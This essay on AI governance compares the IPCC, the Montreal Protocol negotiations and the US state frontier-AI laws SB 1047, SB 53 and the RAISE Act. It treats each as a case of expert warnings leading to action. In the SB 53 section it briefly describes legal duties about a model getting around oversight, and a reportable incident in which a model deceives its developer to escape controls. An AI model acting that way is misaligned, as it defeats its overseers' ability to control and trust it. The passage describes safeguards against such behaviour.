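Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that the IPCC tends to understate climate change, though sceptics have long accused it of exaggerating. They reviewed studies that compared IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001, for example, the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but it rose by 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic had shrunk faster than the models predicted, and none of the projections accounted for the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

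Brysse and colleagues call this tendency "erring on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a dull one. They may also fear attacks of the kind that Santer suffered. A consensus rule can add to the effect because the wording everyone accepts may leave out extreme possibilities, as *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) notes in drawing lessons from the IPCC for AI researchers. Scientific American's *Scientists Have Been Underestimating the Pace of Climate Change* brought the argument to a wider audience.

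The reply is that the main projections were good. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) checked 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observations, and 14 did once the researchers corrected for differences between assumed and actual emissions and other influences. Brysse and colleagues had themselves reported that the 1990 projections of both temperature and sea level were too high. In Science Feedback's *New York Times op-ed claiming scientists underestimated climate change lacks supporting evidence*, the climate scientist Alexis Berg objected that researchers had made broadly consistent projections since at least the 1980s.

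Even sea level, the strongest example of the panel's understatement, now looks less clear. In 1996 the panel's best estimate was a rise of 8 cm over the next three decades, and satellites have measured 9 cm, according to a Tulane University analysis reported in heise online's *Climate change*. The panel underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets, the most dangerous component, by 2 cm, so other errors must have partly cancelled this one.

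Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used language models to score about 114,000 pairs of matched claims from the panel's six reports and from newspapers. The summaries for policymakers leaned towards the severe end of the technical evidence, though always within the accepted ranges, and newspapers leaned further. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, considers the result for the summaries very significant and reports that the scores from all three language models pointed in the same direction. The study is a single working paper that relies on automated scoring. Its result is compatible with what Brysse and colleagues found, since a summary can be more severe than its chapters even when the chapters understate the problem.

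On balance, the panel has been accurate about average temperature but too cautious about some poorly understood, fast-moving processes, especially ice sheets. Those processes matter most for a government worried about catastrophe.

A warning that governments act on can also look exaggerated afterwards. In May 2026 conservative American outlets called a scientific paper proof of alarmism because it judged the highest-emission scenarios less plausible than before. The advocacy group Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision* notes that even *National Review*, one of these outlets, acknowledged that the change could be read as justifying current climate policy.

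### What carries over to AI

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | 195 member governments, under the WMO and UNEP | Commissioned by governments at Bletchley Park; Britain provides the secretariat and the chair has the final say | UN General Assembly, which appoints the 40 members |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary; general acceptance of the chapters | None; government nominees comment on a draft | None; members control the text |
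| Speed | A full round every five to eight years, with special reports in between | Yearly, with short updates | Yearly; members wrote the first report in about six weeks |
| Evidence base | Mostly peer-reviewed research, much of it on public measurements | Published research, much of it from AI companies | Published research and company documents; nothing on military uses |
| Link to a treaty | Feeds negotiations under the 1992 climate convention | None; editions have appeared shortly before summits | None; reports to the Global Dialogue, which makes no binding agreements |

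Speed is the most obvious obstacle to copying the IPCC. At the pace the UN's AI panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete would double eight to fifteen times in a five-year assessment round, and the IPCC's rounds have been getting longer. Governments would find it hard to approve a yearly report line by line. As a compromise, they could approve a page or two of core findings each year and leave the rest to the scientists. That would give them a text they could not easily disown, which neither AI assessment has done.

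Climate and AI differ more deeply in who controls the evidence. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii and Antarctica since the late 1950s, and no company can switch the instruments off. Exxon's researchers had good projections, but university scientists had equally good ones, so the oil industry could deny the science but not hide it. An AI company can hide what an unreleased model does, and the IPCC's procedures are of little use against that, because they help experts weigh published evidence, not obtain unpublished evidence.

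The IPCC's calibrated language would transfer easily to AI assessments. The Safety Report and the UN panel both describe uncertainty in ordinary prose, and a shared scale would let governments see whether scientists had become more or less sure between editions. Rules for recording serious minority views would also address some of the complaints about the UN panel. Such rules may matter more in AI than in climate science, because experts disagree more widely and governments most need to hear about the extreme outcomes. The IPCC's record suggests that consensus texts tend to be weakest on those outcomes.

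Governments under the climate convention also ask the IPCC particular questions, as they did about 1.5°C, and some have laws containing a number that a new finding can change. The AI assessments have no equivalent. *Potential futures for the IPCC's approach to artificial intelligence*, an article by Buck and colleagues about how the panel might use AI tools, describes the panel's social function as creating a shared basis of reality for dealing with climate change. A shared account of AI risk would be useful too, but in climate policy it took effect mostly where a treaty, statute or court already provided a way to act on it.

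AI may be easier to regulate than emissions because the costs would fall on fewer people. Limiting emissions affects nearly everyone who drives, heats a house or buys cement, whereas safety rules for frontier models would directly affect only a handful of companies. The ozone treaties also began with a small number of producers, and governments reached them much faster than climate agreements. But AI companies have a great deal of money, and their governments see them as a national asset in a race with rivals, so the temptation to let other countries go first is at least as strong as it was at Kyoto.

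## The ozone treaties of 1985 and 1987

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, in September 1987, 13 years after the first warning about the ozone layer and before anyone had shown that ozone loss had harmed a person. At the time, scientists could not explain the Antarctic ozone hole, their most alarming observation, and had not reliably detected ozone loss over the regions where most people live. The science was therefore less settled than people who want an AI treaty often suggest when they credit the protocol's success to a clear scientific consensus.

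### The warning of 1974 and the spray-can ban

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that chemists developed around 1930 for refrigerators. Manufacturers later used them in air conditioners, foams and, above all, aerosol cans. CFCs are cheap and non-toxic, do not burn, and react with almost nothing, so they survive in the lower atmosphere and drift up to the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes one of the three oxygen atoms in an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. When it meets a loose oxygen atom, it releases the one it took and can react with more ozone, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs the ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Some CFCs last for a century or more, so the damage continues long after factories stop making them.

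Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, published this theory in *Nature* in 1974. A year earlier, two scientists in Michigan studying rocket exhaust had worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone, but they knew of no large source of chlorine at that height. Molina and Rowland identified one. They reached their conclusion by reasoning and had no measurements of lost ozone.

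American consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). He thinks they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and a spray can is easy to give up. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and endanger health. The EPA banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and their use in American aerosols fell by nearly 95%. The United States had accounted for almost half of the world's CFC use.

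The 1978 ban is arguably better evidence than the Montreal Protocol that a warning can replace an incident, because it was a binding law that followed only a theory and heavy press coverage. It was also cheap, since Americans could switch to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants, and the ban did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners or foams.

Other countries did not follow the American ban on aerosols, and most European governments relied on voluntary emissions codes. In March 1977 UNEP brought together experts from 32 countries, who wrote a plan for research and monitoring, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*. Christie (2009), in *The scientific consensus*, quotes the view that in 1978 scientists agreed only that CFCs were a potentially serious but unconfirmed danger. The warning then seemed to weaken, as the US National Academy of Sciences cut its estimate of the ozone that CFCs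 would eventually destroy from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% by 1984. In 1982 members of the American delegation to the international talks said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

### The Vienna Convention and the ozone hole

In 1983 the United States changed its position and asked other countries to ban CFCs in aerosols too. Europeans noticed that this would cost Americans almost nothing. Britain, whose chemical company ICI exported CFCs, was among the strongest opponents. The talks produced only the Vienna Convention of March 1985, which committed governments to research, cooperation and monitoring. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, many people were disappointed that the convention contained no controls, but its signatories agreed to resume talks on a protocol and aim to finish within two years.

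Two months later, in May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish because the result seemed so hard to believe. Software processing American satellite data had treated readings that low as probable errors. When NASA's scientists rechecked the data, they confirmed the loss and produced coloured maps of a hole covering the continent. *The New York Times* printed one of the maps that November.

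The other expert text of the period was *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, an assessment that the WMO published in 1986 with UNEP, NASA and other sponsors. About 150 scientists from several countries spent more than a year on its nearly 1,100 pages and concluded that continued growth in CFC use would cause large losses of ozone. The European Commission's sponsorship made it harder for European governments to dismiss the report as American science.

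Formal negotiations on the protocol opened in December 1986. On 16 September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve CFC consumption by 1998 and to freeze consumption of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply. The parties also restricted trade in these substances with countries outside the treaty, so that producers could not escape the rules by moving there.

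Proof of the cause came after the signing. About two weeks later, scientists on an Antarctic expedition announced that they had found high levels of chlorine and the deepest ozone loss yet. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the populated northern hemisphere had fallen between 1969 and 1986. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, dates the proof that CFCs were involved in the hole to that month. Within days of the report, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised to stop making them. In London in 1990 governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply.

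| Date | Government action | Step on the scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1977 | UN plan for ozone research | Attention |
| Late 1970s | European emissions codes | Voluntary commitments |
| 1978 | US ban on CFCs in most aerosols | Binding law |
| 1984–86 | Sponsorship of the WMO and UNEP assessment | Attention |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | New institution, with no limits on CFCs |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Binding law |
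| 1988 | NASA's sponsorship of the Ozone Trends Panel | Attention |
| 1990 | London phase-out and fund | Binding law and a new institution |
| From 2018 | Chinese action against illegal production of CFC-11 | Enforcement |

The response to ozone depletion has lasted longer than the responses in the other cases. Every UN member state has ratified the protocol, and governments have phased out about 99% of the original production and consumption of the controlled substances. If current policies continue, scientists expect the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to IISD's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

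### How the industry changed sides

CFC producers first attacked the theory. A senior DuPont executive told a Senate panel in the 1970s that it was "purely speculative", and manufacturers argued that a year's delay would do no harm and that regulation should wait for proof. They also paid for research. Benedick (2005) told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that when the British government, which opposed controls, stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the hole, the American chemical industry's trade association replaced the money. He attributes the government's decision to politics, and says the American companies hoped to avoid controls but wanted an answer either way.

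In September 1986, three months before negotiations opened, a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs accepted the idea of international controls. DuPont supported a freeze, though not yet a cut. Sunstein admits the reasons are unclear, but several are plausible. CFCs were not especially profitable, and the company had a reputation to protect. It had also made progress on substitutes and expected to do well against foreign rivals if everybody had to switch.

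Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, stresses that the US aerosol ban gave its former opponents a reason to want a treaty. American producers complained that the ban gave European companies an unfair advantage. They could have asked Congress to repeal it, but by 1986 international limits looked like a better way to restore competition. European producers, who faced no such ban, went on citing scientific uncertainty.

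The companies could not replace CFCs in every use in 1987. Benedick says the protocol's targets were initially beyond the best available technology, and that the treaty signaled to the market that research into alternatives would now be profitable. AT&T soon announced a circuit-board cleaner made from citrus fruit, which it had developed with a small Florida company. The political scientist Karen Litfin, quoted by Dialogue Earth, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because there could be no substitutes without regulation, but many people thought regulation was impossible until substitutes existed. The United States solved this by regulating spray cans first, since alternatives for them already existed.

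### Whether the hole moved the negotiators

Benedick maintains that the negotiators deliberately left the Antarctic ozone hole out of their discussions, which would make the Montreal Protocol purely preventive. Most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, since it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. If delegates had relied on it and the cause had turned out to be the weather, opponents could have used the mistake to discredit the whole treaty.

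Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole shaped the talks anyway, by creating a sense of crisis that made precaution seem reasonable. Good evidence supports this. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international assessment, showed delegates pictures of the hole. One delegate later compared the effect to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. The public had seen the pictures too. A documentary called "The Hole in the Sky" appeared on American television in February 1987 and on British television less than two weeks before the signing.

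The two accounts are compatible if the hole made governments readier to accept terms that came from the models. The 50% cut was a compromise between an American proposal of 95% and a European offer of a freeze, and the models suggested that it would keep future losses small. It could not have closed the hole. Scientists later calculated that the Antarctic loss would be permanent even if chlorine in the atmosphere stopped rising, so governments responding to the hole would probably have demanded far more.

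It is difficult to say how much readier the discovery of the ozone hole made governments to accept controls. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries were pressing for controls before May 1985, and the Vienna delegates had already planned to finish a protocol by 1987. But the previous talks had ended in stalemate, and the most important changes of position, by American industry and the European Community, came after the discovery. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, Grundmann (2012) attributes the European change instead to the Greens' first election to the German parliament, and says that Britain was simply outmanoeuvred within the Community.

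The ozone hole is awkward evidence that warnings can replace incidents, because it was a scientific finding that had much of the effect of an incident. Like a focusing event, it appeared suddenly and suggested great future harm, but it had no victims and only scientists could detect it. An equivalent in AI might be a measurement so unexpected and easy to picture that politicians could not treat it as just another test score.

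### How clear the consensus was

Benedick's testimony can be cited on both sides of the argument about consensus. He calls international scientific consensus "essential" to the treaty and scientists' role indispensable, but he also says the science "remained speculative" while he was negotiating. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and the models predicted no global loss for at least 20 years at existing emissions. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level even showed a decrease.

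He does not quite contradict himself, because scientists agreed about some things and not others. By 1986 they largely accepted that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone and that rapid growth in emissions would be dangerous. They also shared a body of data, which Benedick regards as the precondition for a political deal, but they disagreed about how large the loss would be and what was happening over Antarctica. The claim that Montreal rested on clear consensus therefore holds for the mechanism, but scientists had not settled the extent of the harm. The claim probably reflects some hindsight, since the strongest evidence arrived in the months after the signing. Sunstein himself lists the Trends Panel of 1988 among the assessments that helped prepare the way for the treaty, which was signed in 1987.

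The sociologist Reiner Grundmann goes further, arguing in *Ozone and climate* (Grundmann, 2006) that ambitious policy does not require scientific consensus, since governments regulated CFCs under uncertainty. He also argues that climate negotiators achieved much less with a large consensus behind them, which the IPCC's record supports. He thinks ambitious policy depends on pressure from leading countries and a public expectation that something will be done. In a 2018 article, he also disputes Benedick's reading of the Trends Panel, saying its members agreed that ozone was declining but not on the cause.

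Grundmann's comparison provides the one counterexample needed to refute the view that full consensus must come before action. But two cases that differ in so many other ways cannot show that leadership and expectation make the difference. He also describes ozone as a "tame" problem, with a recognisable solution, and climate change as a "wicked" one that governments can only manage. This difference may explain more than leadership does. Once governments had decided to act on ozone, they knew which products to remove and could tell when they had succeeded.

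This is somewhat encouraging for AI policy, because governments need not wait for experts to agree on how bad the outcome will be. But the ozone negotiators agreed on which substance would do the damage, while AI experts still disagree about whether the danger lies in a model's size, its abilities, its goals or the people using it.

### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein has a simpler explanation for the contrast with climate, namely that the American government thought one treaty was a bargain and the other was not. He relies on an EPA estimate from the time of the negotiations, in 1985 dollars:

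| | United States acts alone | All countries join the protocol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits to the United States | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Costs to the United States | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net benefits | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |

Most of the benefit came from avoiding skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million American skin cancer deaths by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50% cut. Acting alone would have brought the United States benefits many times greater than the costs, but the gain would not have lasted. By 2100 the EPA expected a 50% loss of ozone without controls and 49% if only the United States acted, because other countries' emissions would have grown. With the treaty it expected a loss of just over 1%. The United States therefore had reason both to act first and to persuade other countries to follow. By contrast, the best-known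 estimates for the Kyoto Protocol showed high costs and small benefits for Americans.

The figures are open to question because they cover nearly two centuries and depend on a low discount rate, which gives considerable weight to distant deaths. The EPA also wanted the treaty. Sunstein replies that governments act on the costs and benefits they perceive, whether or not the estimates are right. The lawyer Daniel Magraw, responding to Sunstein, objected that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable and that the comparison plays down how different the two problems are.

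In his 2012 reply, Grundmann argues on historical grounds that cost-benefit analysis was not decisive, and that officials in the EPA, the State Department, NASA and elsewhere won a strong treaty despite long resistance from the Reagan White House. Benedick's account supports him on the resistance. Late in the negotiations, opponents inside the administration tried to reverse the American position and remove Benedick. They suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule that followed helped lead Reagan to confirm the strong position personally. But Benedick also described a study by the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that the benefits far outweighed the costs, as "a major break" in that dispute. The United States already had a strong position by then, so the economists probably rescued it rather than created it.

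Sunstein's explanation is also incomplete. Britons and Germans get skin cancer too, but their governments still opposed a cut. Neither country had a domestic industry that expected to gain from one. The costs to a few large companies seem to have mattered at least as much as the benefits to the public, and American officials were fortunate that by 1987 both considerations favored a cut.

### The conditions for early action, applied to frontier AI

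Three conditions made it easier to act on ozone before harm was visible: there were few producers, substitutes were available or within reach, and the leading state gained even by acting alone. Frontier AI best meets the first condition. Five companies in four countries (DuPont, Allied Chemical, Hoechst, ICI and Atochem) dominated CFC production. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reproduces a safety index that grades seven leading AI developers, five American-owned and two Chinese. A government could convene all seven without much difficulty.

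AI companies would be harder to persuade than CFC producers were. A chemical group that gave up CFCs still had hundreds of other products, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic sell little except access to their models. Making CFCs also required a factory, but anyone can copy an open-weight model.

AI has no close equivalent of the pump spray. A substitute for CFCs had to do the same job without the chlorine, but with AI the useful ability and the dangerous one are often the same. A model that finds security flaws can help both defenders and attackers. The closest substitute is a model with safeguards strong enough to make it acceptable, and the developers are not close to building one. According to the index, none of the seven scored above a D for its plans to manage extreme risks. The ozone case suggests that legislators need not wait for safeguards to be ready, because a firm deadline can make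 them worth developing. However, chemists in 1987 knew what a substitute had to do, while AI researchers have no agreed test for a safe model.

The condition about the leading state is the least certain. The United States has most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so American rules could reduce much of the risk from the most capable models, at least for a while. The ozone rules could be judged by comparing a $21 billion cost with a countable number of prevented cancers, but there is no agreed estimate of the harm that AI rules would prevent. Many American officials also think the main cost of AI rules would be losing a race with China. Grey and Segerie warn that competition pushes companies to release models before adequate testing, and that coordination can fail even when everyone agrees on the problem. Competition was a much smaller obstacle for ozone, because no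 government thought the largest CFC producer would dominate the others.

The sequence of the 1970s and 1980s may still be worth copying. The United States first regulated a use of CFCs that was easy to give up, and its companies then wanted their competitors to face the same rules. A modest American law on frontier models could have a similar effect, unless the companies found it easier to get the law repealed than to get it extended abroad.

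Governments could also check whether other countries were complying. In 2018 researchers reported that the atmosphere contained more CFC-11 than official figures could explain. They later traced much of the excess to eastern China, where the authorities shut down illegal producers. As with carbon dioxide, scientists could take these measurements without any company's consent, but they need the developer's consent to test an unreleased AI model.

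## State AI laws in the United States: expert warnings against industry lobbying

The American ban on CFC aerosols gave chemical companies a reason to want the same rules abroad. Several US states have passed rules for frontier AI models ahead of Congress, and much of the AI industry has instead asked Congress to override them. The most important case is California, where the legislature passed a bill on frontier models, SB 1047, in 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later, after a report by experts he had chosen, he signed a narrower bill, SB 53. No AI disaster happened in between, so this is the closest case in AI of an expert report leading to binding law without a visible incident.

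### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. According to *SB 53* (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, 2025), a staff summary of the later bill, developers would have had to adopt a safety protocol before training, install a shutdown mechanism, assess risks and submit to outside audits. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. The state could have sued if a developer took too little care and its model caused a catastrophe. Wiener also proposed whistleblower protections and CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

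The blogger thezvi writes in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, publishing it and following it. This describes the bill's protocols fairly but omits the audits, the limit on release and the liability, which caused most of the controversy.

In August 2024 Wiener weakened the bill in response to critics, including the developer Anthropic. He dropped a proposed state agency and the criminal penalties for lying to the state about safety, and he limited the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

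### Scientists and companies on both sides

Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to the governor on 7 August, calling SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*). They stressed that the bill required no licence or prior permission and left companies to assess their own risks. They predicted that the mistake of rejecting it would become more evident within a year, as more capable systems appeared.

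In September, more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies also backed the bill. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon widen access to biological weapons and make cyberattacks on infrastructure easier, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). Unlike university scientists, such employees can have inside knowledge of unreleased models. OpenAI, where some of them had worked, opposed the bill.

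The best-known scientific opponent was Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who built the image database that helped start the deep learning boom. She argued in *Fortune* that the bill would hurt small developers, universities and open-source work. Bengio's reply in the same magazine, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (2024), called it a "light touch and measured first step". Andrew Ng, a founder of Google's AI research group Google Brain, wanted lawmakers to regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. According to VentureBeat's *AI safety showdown*, Yann LeCun of Meta said many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI could soon do. He attributed this to inexperience and to overestimating their employers' lead. The scientists disagreed about more than this bill, but their disagreement meant that a governor could cite a famous researcher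 in support of either decision.

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged to the federal government. After the August amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill, although it would have covered his own AI company. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator organised much of the opposition. Some opponents told founders that they could go to prison for failing to predict how others would misuse their models. But the criminal provision concerned false statements to the state, and Wiener had removed it by the end of August.

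Several of the governor's fellow Democrats wanted a veto. Nancy Pelosi, Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren argued that the bill could stifle innovation and pointed to work under way in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, Joseph Gordon-Levitt sign letter* (2024). On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the amendments had improved the bill but still saw "substantial problems" with it.

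Both sides claimed public support. The bill's sponsors said 77% of California voters were in favour. The forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed, but public commentary now can assist* repeats this figure without giving the poll question. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 65% support in early August after describing the bill as a requirement for safety tests with liability for careless developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28% support and 46% opposition after telling people that a state agency would decide how companies could develop AI, and that small startups might face fines of tens of millions of dollars. Few voters probably knew much about the bill, so the polls largely measured reactions to the pollsters' descriptions.

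### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, The Hill reported. He also said the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, according to Digitpatrox's *California governor vetoes major AI safety bill*. He wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology, but he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

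Newsom's point about size had some merit, since in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model that had cost far less to train than its American rivals. But SB 53, which he signed a year after the veto, also covered only models trained with enormous computing power and applied most of its duties only to very large companies. This suggests that size was not his main objection. It probably mattered more that SB 53 dropped the audits, the limit on release and the liability that companies had fought.

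### The working group's report

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that experts would help the state develop guardrails. He asked Li to lead the work with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a computing dean at Berkeley. Li had been a prominent opponent of the bill, which protected the group from the charge that it was a front for the bill's supporters. The group published a draft in March 2025, received over 60 comments, and issued its final report on 17 June.

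In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill, but they rejected the view that policy must wait for observed harm. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage, and that governments can also learn from simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. They gave the cautionary examples of tobacco and oil companies that had concealed what they knew, but said AI companies did not necessarily share those motives.

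Their list of what had changed since the veto is the most useful part for judging that decision. OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists in a test. Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Lessig had predicted evidence of this kind within a year, and a group co-led by Li was now reporting it. But the evidence came mostly from the companies' own publications, and the group still described the evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as unclear but growing.

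Because the evidence was incomplete, Bommasani and colleagues recommended policies that would produce more of it. They wanted developers to publish more about safety, since 14 large developers scored an average of 31% on an index for openness about how they reduced risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects after release. They also wanted incident reporting like that in aviation, and whistleblower protection that covered dangerous conduct even when it was legal. They recommended a legal safe harbour for independent evaluators, because companies' terms of service often prohibited the research needed to find flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for this protection in an open letter in March 2024.

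### What became law and what legislators dropped

Wiener turned many of these recommendations into SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Working group | SB 53 (law) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety plans | Adopt a protocol before training | Disclose safety and security practices | Publish a framework and follow it |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No recommendation | No limit on release |
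| Outside checks | Mandatory audits | Independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | Disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Incidents | Report to the state | Mandatory reports from developers, voluntary ones from users | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected, possibly including contractors | Protected if their job involves safety risks |
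| Coverage | Models costing over $100 million to train | Do not rely on computing power alone or on ordinary measures of company size | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, more for repeat violations | No recommendation | $1 million per violation |

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) introduced the duty most relevant to internal deployment. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of such risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Officials could therefore learn of a danger before the public does, which isn't possible with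 open letters or published assessments. But the company does the assessing, and the summaries are exempt from public records requests.

The final text dropped the safe harbour for evaluators and any duty to report how people use models after release. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation. Under the final text, the Department of Technology only recommends changes each year, and they take effect only if the legislature passes them.

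Legislators also ignored some of the advice on coverage. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against ordinary measures of company size because small firms such as DeepSeek can build influential models, yet the $500 million revenue test is one. A smaller firm that trains a frontier model only has to publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses, and report critical incidents. The $1 million penalty does not apply to these firms.

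The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Three of its four categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke this. An event like the Hugging Face intrusion, which injured nobody, would count only if it fit the fourth category. Bommasani and colleagues had recommended starting with a narrow definition so that regulators would not be overwhelmed by reports, but this one may be too narrow to include a warning shot.

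### How much credit the experts deserve

The evidence of influence is stronger for the working group than for the International AI Safety Report. The legislature named the group in its findings and copied several of its principles almost word for word. When the Department of Technology considers new definitions, it must take into account the three criteria the group had proposed for thresholds: how early a developer could know that it was covered, how simple the test is to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result.

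Legislators wanted to regulate AI before the group existed, though. Wiener had already put protocols and whistleblower protection into SB 1047, and he introduced SB 53 in January 2025 with only the whistleblower and CalCompute provisions. The Senate approved SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May. After the final report, amendments in the Assembly added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, and the Assembly passed the bill by 45 to 7. A majority for regulation had already existed in 2024, but the experts gave a governor who had vetoed SB 1047 a respectable reason to sign SB 53.

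The strongest rival explanation is that the companies accepted SB 53. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final vote, and most leading developers already published safety frameworks, as they had promised at Seoul in 2024. The groups that co-sponsored the bill told legislators that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". A developer can meet the reporting duty through the system card, the technical document that usually accompanies a new model. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet still opposed the bill, but the industry did not mount another campaign as large as the one in 2024.

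The experts therefore seem to have supplied the list of measures, while what the companies would tolerate limited how much of it became law. Most of what legislators left out would have let outsiders check a developer's claims, so California's law relies more on trust than on verification, although the group's motto was "trust but verify". SB 53 still makes an important change, because a company that breaks its own published framework or misleads the public about it now risks a penalty. Even for the smallest company that can incur it, the maximum penalty is 0.2% of revenue, so reputation probably matters more.

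SB 53 is binding law on the five-step scale and has been in force since January 2026. It is harder to say whether the law has reached enforcement, because the state does not have to publish its first summary of incidents until 2027.

### New York, Illinois and a second California bill

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. The original text prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to SB 53. The changes cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed the limit on release. The act still gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, a shorter deadline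 than SB 53's, and creates an oversight office. It takes effect in January 2027. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, written before the final changes, compared the two laws as a guide to where American policy was heading.

In both states, legislators were willing to go further than the governor, and no AI disaster forced either to act. Both governors ended up accepting requirements close to what the largest companies were already doing.

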